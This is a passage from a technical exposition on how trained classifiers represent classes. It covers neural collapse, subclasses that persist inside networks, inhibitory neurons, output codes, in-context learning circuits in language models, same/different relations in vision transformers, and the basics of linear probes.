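The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the class means have equal length. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest h·m_c. Since the readout weights are proportional to m_c, that class also has the largest logit if the biases don't favour any class. A collapsed network is in effect a prototype classifier that stores one average per class.

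Under complete collapse, the dot product of h and m_c is L² for every member of the class and −L²/(C − 1) for every other training example. All members of the class have identical activation vectors in the last hidden layer, so earlier layers must have merged them. A network that still has separate units for subclasses in that layer hasn't collapsed in this sense.

The usual measure of collapse can miss such a network, however. Kothapalli gives the measure as

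NC1 = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_W describes the spread within classes, Σ_B describes the spread between class means, † marks a kind of matrix inverse, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. In effect, the formula divides the spread within classes by the spread between them, but only along directions in which the class means differ. In the network with h₁ and h₂, the members average (½, ½) and the non-members average (0, 0), so the means differ along (1, 1). The two members differ along (1, −1), which the formula does not count, so NC1 is 0, the value for perfect collapse, even though the members' activation vectors are orthogonal.

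### Subclasses that survive

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) examined whether trained image classifiers still distinguish subclasses that share a label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 using only the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the representations in its last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters.

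The two original classes inside each cluster remained separate. Yang and colleagues reduced the activation vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then split each cluster in two with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, producing ten groups without using the original labels. They trained a new readout to predict these groups from the full activation vectors and tested it on new photographs. After they matched the groups to the class names as well as possible, the readout identified the correct original class more than 93 per cent of the time, about as often as a network trained on all ten labels.

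T-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are, and the researchers had to specify the number of groups for k-means. Neither explains the accuracy, since splitting each merged class at random would give about 50 per cent. The subclasses also remained distinct after 1,000 training passes through the data.

Similarities in the data shape the activations early in training, and the labels then reshape them. The activation vectors for photographs from the same original class drew together first, and those for the two halves of each merged class drew together later. When Yang and colleagues instead split every original class at random into two labels, the activation vectors again approached ten clusters before separating towards twenty.

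How much of the separation between subclasses survives depends on how different they are. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which its makers grouped into 20 natural superclasses. In a network trained on the superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the other invertebrates in their superclass were more distinct. When the researchers assigned classes to superclasses at random, the subclasses were much better separated. Network design also matters. The subclasses of CIFAR-10 survived in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design.

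Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a network much like the one with h₁ and h₂. It has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden units. The data form four clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other, with one label for two of the clusters and the opposite label for the other two. After training, two examples from the same cluster have far more similar activation vectors than two examples from different clusters with the same label, because the hidden units come to match the cluster centres better than they match the noise in single examples. The theorem requires very many input dimensions and few examples. For instance, one setting that satisfies its conditions has a million input dimensions, about 80 examples and 14 hidden units. The theorem shows that training can keep subclasses apart even when the labels don't distinguish them, but large classifiers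 are far from meeting its conditions.

None of this proves that the network computes the merged label separately for cats and ships. Their activation vectors could share a large component that produces the label and have a small difference that doesn't affect the readout. Clustering would find the two groups in either case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to remove the units that respond to cats and check whether ships keep the label.

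### What limits collapse

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the conditions under which researchers usually expect collapse. There can be at most one more class than there are units in the last hidden layer. Each class needs the same number of examples, inputs with nearly identical activation vectors should have the same label, and training has to continue well after the training error reaches zero. Many practical classifiers violate at least one of these conditions.

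Theory explains why collapse is a good solution, but is less informative about whether training finds it. Most proofs use the unconstrained features model, which treats the activation vectors of the last hidden layer as numbers that training can set freely. As Yang and colleagues point out, this model omits the input data, so such proofs can't show what happens to subclasses. Later work models more of the network. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analyse a three-layer network together with its data and prove that the spread within classes must be small wherever the training loss is low and nearly flat. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) concerns the best possible solution for two common designs, which ordinary training may not reach.

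One obstacle to neural collapse is the standard training objective, which combines a loss on the labels with a penalty on large readout weights. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that training can shrink the readout weights and enlarge the activation vectors by the same factor. This lowers the penalty without changing the logits, so the objective can keep improving without collapse. Penalising the weights, activations and biases together prevents this.

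Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran that found collapse only on training data, and work by Galanti, György and Hutter that found it on test data and even on new classes. Collapse on training data alone would be poor evidence of a shared feature, because such a feature has to respond to new members of the class.

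A class can be well collapsed without having a unit of its own. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units each. On CIFAR-10, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end. By then, about 24 per cent of the units were dead for an average class, meaning they stayed at zero for all its training images. About half of the units were dead for some classes and active for others. On CIFAR-100, all but one of the 4,096 units were dead for some classes and active for others. A typical unit in these networks is therefore active for several classes, and the pattern of active and silent units identifies the class.

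Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also divided each class at random into two halves and compared the correlations between units' activations in each half. On CIFAR-10, these correlations differed between the halves about 60 times as much at the end of training as at the start. This is compatible with collapse because correlations don't measure the size of the variation. The activation vectors of a class can bunch tightly together while the little variation that remains becomes more erratic. The dead units explain only part of the increase, since it remained when the researchers left out the units that were dead for many classes.

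### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. Each class consists of all the texts that a given token can follow. The texts that a comma can follow have little in common, so token classes are an extreme case of different inputs sharing one label.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, each treated as a class, but the last hidden layer had only 64 to 1,024 units. That is far too few for every pair of class means to have a cosine of −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes, because C such vectors need C − 1 dimensions.

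The stories also rule out complete collapse within classes. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. A model computes the same activation vector each time it reads this opening, so the comma class shares that vector with other classes, and the classes can't all shrink to separate points.

The models still moved partway toward collapse as they grew larger and trained for longer. The spread within classes shrank, the class means became more evenly spaced, and the models' predictions more often matched the class with the nearest mean. But the class means did not line up with the readout weights, so one of the four parts of collapse was missing.

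Partial collapse correlated with better predictions on new text, even among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. In that group, agreement with the nearest class mean accounted for about half of the variation in performance. The largest of the 230 models had 205 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and none was further trained to follow instructions. The results concern token prediction, so they don't show that a language model merges all examples of a broader concept, such as a harmful request.

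### Where in the network subclasses merge

Merging usually happens gradually over many layers. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) computed the mean of each class at each layer, assigned each input to the class with the nearest mean, and checked whether that class matched the network's final label. Mismatches were less common in deeper layers, both in ResNets trained on photographs and in BERT, a language model they trained further to sort sentences into two classes. Mismatches at a given layer also tended to decrease as training continued after the network reached zero errors.

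They then added a penalty for activation vectors that lie far from their class mean in the intermediate layers. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, final test accuracy rose from 54.11 to 56.65 per cent. However, they chose the penalty's settings using the test set, so the true gain may be smaller.

A network's labels can agree with the nearest-mean rule even when it hasn't merged the subclasses. In the network with h₁ and h₂, each member is about 0.71 from the members' average and 1 from the non-members' average, so the rule labels every input correctly even though different members activate different units.

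A measure based on nearby images is more sensitive to separation within a class. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (2026) models movement between images with similar activation vectors and estimates how much of it stays within a class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, this share rose from 0.148 near the input to 0.718 in the last block of layers. The strongest remaining links between classes joined cats with dogs and airplanes with ships. On CIFAR-100, the share rose only from 0.023 to 0.137. The fraction of links between classes that stayed within a superclass grew from 5.4 to 8.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent if the links were spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Related classes thus drew somewhat closer together, although most links between classes still led outside the superclass.

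Later layers can also split groups that formed in earlier ones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, describes an image classifier in which one layer has a single cluster for all the birds, and clusters for particular kinds of bird appear only in later layers. If the label were "bird", the earlier layer might already contain a shared feature for it, but with narrower labels the network has to separate the birds it had grouped.

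The results for birds and for the merged classes of CIFAR-10 are consistent if we compare the labels with the similarities in the data. Birds resemble one another, so a network can group them first and divide them afterwards. Cats and ships have only the label in common, so a network that receives a single label for both tends to merge them late and incompletely. We should therefore expect shared features more often in classes that follow natural similarities than in classes defined by a rule or a list.

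ImageNet's class "ox" lies between these cases. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) examined it in *ChannelExplorer*, using InceptionV3, a different image classifier from the one Dreyer and colleagues studied. In the last convolutional block, close to the readout, the ox photographs formed two clusters, one of musk oxen and one of bulls. The bison photographs also formed two clusters, one with cold surroundings and one with hot surroundings, so a subclass inside a network needn't be a kind of animal. Ibex, bighorn sheep and cats each formed a single cluster.

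The plots used only 20 photographs per class, and flattening activation vectors to two dimensions can create apparent gaps, but a retraining experiment gives stronger evidence for the clusters. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues checked the subclasses by hand and retrained only the last layer to label the two kinds of ox and the two kinds of bison separately. The network kept its accuracy with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000, so its existing activations were enough to tell the subclasses apart.

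Some apparent subclasses come from mistakes in the data. Among 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat", Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found a separate cluster of actual tigers, which became noticeable only in the last few blocks. A researcher who saw the two clusters but not the photographs might have concluded that the network had learned a disjunctive class, when someone had mislabelled the tigers.

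A class can merge much earlier if one cue is enough. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most of the cat pictures and a blue patch to most of the dog pictures. They clustered the activations at four layers and traced each picture's route through the clusters. Of the 4,578 pictures that followed one route, 4,576 had a blue patch, and the grouping by colour was already visible at the earliest of the four layers. The feature that the dog pictures shared inside this network tracked the patch, and accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 per cent when the researchers randomised the colours.

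Members of a class can also lie in one region without having a shared feature, if non-members lie there too. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a cone-shaped region to the activation vectors of 50 examples of a concept. On average, the region contained about 94 per cent of new examples. For visual concepts, it also contained nearly as many non-members in most of the networks they tested.

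Separate routes to a label are harder to see than separate clusters because they involve the connections between layers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searched a vision transformer for the connections that account for each class. Related classes shared more connections, so the circuit for one corgi breed overlapped more with the circuit for another than with the circuit for "revolver". Repeated searches for the same class found a common core of connections, but the rest differed from run to run. The network may have several partly overlapping ways to reach one label, though some of the variation could come from the search method. If there are several routes, a shared feature would most likely be in the common core, and removing only the core would test whether all members of the class depend on it.

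## Deciding by comparison with other classes, examples and objects

Pooling and disjunction both collect evidence for one class at a time. A label can also depend on how an input compares with the other classes on the list, labelled examples in a prompt, or a second object in the same picture. Inputs grouped this way may have no attribute in common, but the comparison sometimes creates an internal feature that they share.

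### A softmax readout compares classes

Since a constant added to every logit has no effect on the softmax probabilities, adding one vector to every class's readout weights has none either. Let the logit of class c be z_c = w_c·h + b_c, where h is the activation vector. If we add a vector v to every w_c, every logit changes by v·h. This amount varies from input to input, but it is the same for all classes, so it cancels:

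e^(z_c + v·h) / Σ_k e^(z_k + v·h) = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Take h = (1, 2), three classes without biases, and v = (−1, −1):

| Class | Weights | Logit | Weights plus v | New logit | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.73 |
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0.27 |
| ship | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−2, −2) | −6 | 0.005 |

After the change, every logit is negative, but "cat" still wins by the same margin. Adding (−2, 0) instead would set all of cat's weights to zero. Its logit would then be 0 for every input, and the classifier would label this input "cat" only because the logits for dog and ship are negative.

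A researcher who treats the readout weights for "cat" as "the cat direction" has therefore picked one of infinitely many equivalent choices, because the network's probabilities determine only the differences between the classes' weights. In both versions, the cat weights minus the dog weights equal (1, 0). The dot product of this difference with h is 1, so the network assigns "cat" *e* (about 2.7) times the probability of "dog".

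One reply is that training settles this choice, because most networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The sum of ‖w_c + v‖² over the classes is smallest for a single v, minus the average of the weight vectors, so the resulting weight vectors add up to zero. In the example, the average is (2/3, −1/3), and subtracting it gives dog the weights (1/3, 1/3).

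But those weights measure how dog differs from the average class, so they still depend on the other classes. If we remove ship, the average of cat and dog is (1.5, 0). Dog's weights become (−0.5, 0), and its logit for this input falls from 1 to −0.5, although the difference between cat and dog does not change. The centred class means in neural collapse are relative in the same way.

The versions differ only in their readout weights and have the same activation vector h. That vector may or may not contain a feature that all cats share, and the readout weights are a poor guide to whether it does. Softmax also divides the whole probability among the listed classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. By contrast, a network that gives each class its own yes/no probability compares each logit with a fixed threshold, so a shift would change its answers.

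### Neurons that respond to what is missing

Classes can also compete before the readout. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that encode an absence. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept in an input if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. They use "concept" to mean a family of input patterns, such as dog snouts, that affect the neuron in the same way.

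Such a neuron is easy to build. If s responds to parts of an Irish setter and r to parts of a Sussex spaniel, then

z = ReLU(s − r)

is active when setter parts are present and spaniel parts are missing. The neuron needs a positive input such as s, because the negative weight on r can only lower its activation.

Two common tools for explaining neurons miss this. Attribution methods mark the parts of a picture that influenced an output, and a picture of a setter has no spaniel parts to mark. Feature visualisation searches for the input that activates a neuron most, which won't contain spaniel parts either. Hesse and colleagues adapted both tools by computing attributions for a class on pictures of other classes and by searching for the inputs that activate a neuron least, with activation measured before ReLU removes negative values.

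They first trained a very small network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds of image contained red and blue pixels, so the second class differed only in having no green pixel. The logit for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. The weights for the other logit were roughly the opposite, as they must be when there are only two classes and their weights add up to zero.

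For classifiers trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took each channel or neuron in the last layer before the readout, found the 100 images that activate it most, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch that activates the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the averages were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24, in the same order. The larger drop with the least-activating patch suggests active inhibition, because a patch that only failed to excite the channel should have acted like the random one. Some drop was likely, however, since the researchers selected these patches for low activation.

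They then looked at ResNet-50 channels that matter for particular classes. These channels often responded to parts of one class and were lowest for parts of closely related classes. For example, Border Collies excited one channel, while Leonbergers, another dog breed, inhibited it. This part of the study relies on inspecting examples and assumes that single neurons represent the concepts.

Negative weights can keep a feature from responding to lookalikes. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, give the example of a banana feature that has to stay inactive for duck bills. They also warn that inhibition can be meaningless, because in a layer with superposition, negative weights may only cancel interference between unrelated features. That explanation is less likely for the dog breeds, since random interference would seldom pair a class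 with its closest relatives.

An experiment with photographs of skin lesions gives more direct evidence that absent features affect labels. Hesse and colleagues put a coloured patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one, then penalised the network for treating the patch as evidence for "benign". When they put patches in only the malignant test images, the network still recognised just 17 per cent of the malignant lesions. Also penalising the patch's influence on the "malignant" logit raised this to 43 per cent. The network had evidently also learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

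An absence can't be a class's shared feature by itself. All Border Collies lack the parts of a Leonberger, but so do all ships. However, an absence can make another feature more selective. If a channel responds to several similar breeds, inhibition can suppress its response to all but one. The feature the channel then detects depends partly on which other breeds the network had to distinguish.

### A class as a pattern of yes/no answers

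Error-correcting output codes define a class entirely by how it differs from the others. Each yes/no question divides all the classes into two groups, and a class's pattern of answers is its codeword. For each input, a separate binary classifier predicts the answer to each question, and the system chooses the class whose codeword differs from the predictions in the fewest places.

Here is a code with six questions for eight classes, where 1 means yes:

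| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| ship | 000000 |
| truck | 001011 |
| frog | 010101 |
| bird | 011110 |
| horse | 100110 |
| deer | 101101 |
| cat | 110011 |
| dog | 111000 |

Any two codewords differ in at least three places, so the system can tolerate one wrong answer. If a photograph of a dog produces 111100, the answers differ from the codeword for dog in one place and from every other codeword in at least two. The answer to each question is yes for four of the eight classes, so no question detects dogs specifically, and for ships the answer to all six is no.

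An ordinary linear readout can do the matching. If we write yes as +1 and no as −1 and use each class's codeword as its weights, the logit is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. With all six answers correct, a dog gets a logit of 6 for "dog" and at most 0 for any other class. A single direction therefore separates dogs from everything else, but only the readout computes the projection onto it. The classes can still be told apart after any one question is removed, because every two codewords still differ in at least two places. The networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, in which the pattern of active and silent units identifies the class, are somewhat similar.

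N yes/no answers form at most 2^N patterns, so telling K classes apart takes at least log₂ K questions, or 10 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are enough when the questions are random. In its model, the centre of each class is a random point. Each question is a random hyperplane, a flat boundary through the origin, and the answer is the side the point lies on.

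With many dimensions, the directions to any two random points are almost at right angles, so a random hyperplane separates them about half the time. The chance that N hyperplanes all fail to separate a given pair is then about 2^−N. There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, so the chance that any two classes end up with the same codeword is at most about

(K²/2) · 2^−N

About 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) hyperplanes are enough to keep this chance below δ. For 1,000 classes and a 1 per cent chance of failure, that is about 27. Papageorgiou and colleagues prove that many fewer random hyperplanes would not be enough, so the number required is roughly twice the theoretical minimum.

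These 27 questions distinguish only the centres of the classes, while real members vary around them. Let ρ be the spread of the centres divided by the spread of this noise. On average, the noise reverses an answer with probability p = arctan(1/ρ)/π. If the hyperplanes are at right angles to each other, the error rate stays below δ when

N ≥ ln((K − 1)/δ) / E, where E = −ln(½ + √(p(1 − p)))

For 1,000 classes and an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives about 53 questions when ρ is 3 and about 166 when ρ is 1. The formula assumes every answer counts equally. In the simulations, giving more weight to reliable answers worked substantially better, and a trained readout can do this.

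Random hyperplanes need a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. A common alternative divides the classes into two random groups and then looks for a hyperplane that separates them. This almost always fails unless the space has at least about half as many dimensions as there are classes.

The model places its classes at random, so we can't use it to determine whether trained networks use codes. But it does show that a network could distinguish 1,000 classes with a few dozen yes/no features, each shared by hundreds of classes.

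### Comparing an input with examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a class from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In one possible mechanism, similar to exemplar theory, the model compares the new input with each example and copies the labels of those that match.

Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, is well suited to this. An attention head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector at each position it can read. With d numbers in each key, position i gets the weight

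e^(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j e^(q·k_j/√d)

and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose that q = (2, 0, 2, 0), that each value contains the example's label, and that the prompt has three examples:

| Label | Key | q·k | q·k/√d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| foo | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| bar | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| bar | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

"Foo" gets 0.67 and "bar" gets 0.33, so one close example outweighs two distant ones. Medin and Schaffer's rule has the same form. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that statisticians call this calculation Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. It also describes work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' predictions from the models' attention weights with high accuracy.

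The best evidence that trained models label inputs this way comes from Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters up to twelve short sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The models then had to label a new sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, a model can learn what they mean only from the prompt.

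Gao and Gao found that, at the position of each label in the prompt, the value contains the label itself and the key contains the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class into the key. About ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

They tested this by copying activations between prompts that differed in one respect. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the correct answer, and in Qwen3-4B the values at the label positions in nine later layers carried 86 per cent of the effect. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the margin, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's, by 2.87. Most of this effect ran through the keys, since copying only the keys in those layers lowered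 the margin by 2.35. Disabling twenty of the reading heads lowered the margin by 0.74, whereas disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

However, replacing an example's sentence with a different one of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the models did not compare the sentences in full. The keys record the class along a single direction, while the class of the new sentence to be classified has a separate code, much of which is written by two heads. The models therefore use the examples to learn which label goes with which side of a distinction they already represent. They never learned rules based on distinctions they don't represent in this way, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label positions by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

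So even a label assigned by comparison with examples can depend on a shared internal feature. For example, sentences labelled "foo" may share a direction for pleasantness, even though the word "foo" has no connection with pleasantness outside the prompt.

The attention formula describes the reading heads fairly well. Suppose that n of the N examples match the new sentence. Let L be a head's score for a matching example, relative to a score of zero for the others. Let S be its score for the first position in the prompt, where these heads put attention they don't use, and let R be the contribution of all other positions. The share of attention on the matching examples is then

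n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

With constants fitted for each head on twelve-example prompts, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. With one example per class, its median error was 0.07. With eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15, and the formula overestimated the share for more than 90 per cent of the heads. The total attention each head gave to matching examples was nearly fixed, so extra examples divided that total further instead of adding to it.

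The heads can also attend to the first position, in which case they copy nothing. In Qwen3-4B, they put most of their attention there when each label appeared only once in the prompt. With one example per class, the model gave the right label only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent with six.

Comparisons of behaviour give weaker support. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave the same labelled examples to three language models and two simple classifiers: k-nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among the examples most similar to the input, and logistic regression, which fits a linear boundary. On average, the language models' labels agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression. But accurate classifiers agree with each other however they work, so a small difference in agreement is weak evidence of how the language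 models choose labels.

The disagreements are more informative. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to sort by sentiment, nearest neighbours reached 72 per cent with ten examples, while the language models reached 90 to 93 per cent. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with a single example. One example can't illustrate both classes, so the model must have relied on what it had learned about sentiment in training.

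*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) presents the strongest evidence against a simple match-and-copy account. It compares two kinds of attention head in twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Function-vector heads produce a compact code for the task, and adding this code to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. On the function-vector account, the model uses the examples to identify the task, then processes the new input without comparing it with each example.

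Some heads act to a degree as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top heads of each kind except those that also ranked high for the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it considerably, and the gap grew with model size.

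*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) argues that copying labels from the examples can't explain any success when the correct label isn't among them, because a model that only copied would always fail in such cases.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found that information about the task is spread over the answers in all the examples. Replacing the activations at every answer position at once made the model switch to another task in up to 96 per cent of cases, but no single example was necessary. These results fit a task code built from many examples, but they also fit comparison, since a model with several matching examples can lose one and still find the label.

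Yin and Steinhardt's results conflict less with Gao and Gao's than they appear to. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their response to repeated random tokens, whereas the heads Gao and Gao describe match sentences by class and don't necessarily respond to exact repetition. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the heads with the highest induction scores even made other heads attend more to the examples. Disabling induction heads therefore doesn't test whether a model compares classes.

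The tasks also differed in their labels. A model has to learn invented labels from the examples, but it can also use the meaning of familiar ones. When Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, about half of the margin followed the examples and half the meaning of the words. When they swapped the two words, the halves nearly cancelled out. As models increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the part that followed the examples grew faster than the part that followed meaning. Comparison with examples is well supported for arbitrary labels, two classes and fairly small models, but it is only part of the explanation when the labels already have meanings.

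### "Same" and "different" as classes

A picture of two red circles and a picture of two blue squares both belong to the class "same", although they share no colour or shape. Membership depends on how the objects within a picture compare with each other. When each object is represented by a single number, the network with h₁ and h₂ from the discussion of disjunction makes this comparison, because its output is the distance between x₁ and x₂.

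A network could also memorise every matching pair. With 16 colours and 16 shapes there are 256 objects, so "same" would become a disjunctive class with 256 subclasses. The network would label pairs of familiar objects correctly but fail on new objects.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) used these 256 objects to study vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them with attention. In the discrimination task, a picture contains two objects, and the label is "same" if both colour and shape match. In the relational match-to-sample task, a picture contains two pairs of objects. The label is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so a picture of four different objects can be labelled "same".

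The clearest results came from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images, after further training on these tasks. During a perceptual stage, roughly the first half of its layers, most attention stayed within each object. In the relational stage that followed, attention moved between objects. In the task with two pairs, attention between the members of a pair peaked at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaked later.

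To find out what the perceptual stage produces, Lepori and colleagues looked for one subspace for colour and another for shape, then copied the contents of a single subspace from one picture to another. For example, giving a blue circle the colour code of a red circle should make the network treat it as a red circle. This worked in the early layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards, by which point the comparison no longer depended on these codes.

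They also tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes the network has never represented. They took a picture the network labelled "different" because of its colours, wrote the same invented colour code into both objects, and checked whether the label changed to "same". It usually did for codes made by adding two familiar ones, and the method worked to some extent for mixtures of two familiar codes. The label rarely changed for codes sampled to resemble familiar ones, and never for purely random vectors. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on memorised objects, but it isn't fully general.

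In the task with two pairs, the network has to judge whether each pair matches before it can compare the two judgments. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the judgment about each pair from the activations, which gave them one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair's activations at layer 5 reliably made the network treat the pair as different. Adding the direction that agreed with a pair's existing judgment had little effect. DINOv2, another pretrained vision model, gave similar results, but the other networks did not.

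This is good evidence for a shared internal feature. Matching pairs can differ in every visual attribute and still share a direction, which the network uses well before the readout. However, this is a feature of individual pairs, and the final label "same" also covers pictures in which neither pair matches, so the network must compare further to produce that label.

The accuracies, in per cent, show that success on the training objects doesn't guarantee a general comparison:

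| Earlier training | Images (millions) | Two objects | Two pairs | Two photorealistic objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| None | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

The last column shows how the networks trained on two simple objects performed on realistic scenes without further training. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so only the CLIP network generalised to the realistic scenes. DINOv2 also had two stages and did just as well on the simple objects, so having two stages isn't enough for this kind of generalisation.

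Networks without earlier training could learn the tasks when Lepori and colleagues added penalties to the training. One penalty encouraged separate codes for colour and shape, and the other encouraged attention to move from within objects to between them. Either penalty was enough for the task with two objects, but the task with two pairs required both. Together they raised test accuracy on that task from about 50 to 94 per cent, though only to 77 per cent for new combinations of colour and shape.

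An alternative is to build the comparison into the design. In *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024), the later layers receive only similarity scores between objects and information about their positions, not the objects' colours or shapes, so they can't memorise which objects match.

Changing the training method can also be enough. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks, an older kind of image classifier, on ten versions of the task with different types of shape. With ordinary training, accuracy was close to chance on most versions. They then used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn each version from a few examples. With the same data and design, a network with six convolutional layers reached about 95 per cent accuracy on most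 types of shape that were absent from its training. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes.

Larger models that combine vision and language can match relations too, but they don't all do so by default. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample pictures with an invented name and asked which of two further pictures had the same name. One option repeated the samples' pattern, such as small, large, small, with new objects. The other reused the samples' objects in a different pattern. When answering directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the matching pattern, while GPT-5.4-mini did so only 32 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to reason step by step raised this to 83 per cent. When the pattern was a harder relation, having equal numbers of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5 per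 cent of the time.

Minegishi and colleagues found both kinds of grouping inside models with public weights. Pictures with the same objects had more similar activation vectors in early layers, while pictures with the same pattern had more similar ones in late layers. Copying the output of particular attention heads from one run to another shifted the choice between the two options. A direct answer therefore depended on which kind of comparison influenced the output more. Step-by-step reasoning led to the relational answer without depending on the same heads.

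## What probes and interventions can show about a shared feature

Pooling, disjunction and comparison can all produce the same labels, so telling them apart requires looking at a network's activations. Researchers mainly use probes and interventions for this, and both can mislead. A probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations, can succeed even when a class has no shared feature. An intervention can leave the label unchanged even though the network was using the feature it removed.

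### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether one layer of an image classifier has a feature for dogs. We run some photographs through the network, record the layer's activation vector h for each, and mark each vector 1 for a dog or 0 for anything else. A linear probe then predicts the mark as

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

Here w has one weight per neuron, b is an offset, and g turns the score w·h + b into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's errors without changing the network. The probe classifies an input as "dog" when the score is positive, so the boundary between its two classes is a hyperplane, which b can shift away from the origin. The vector w is a candidate for a dog direction.

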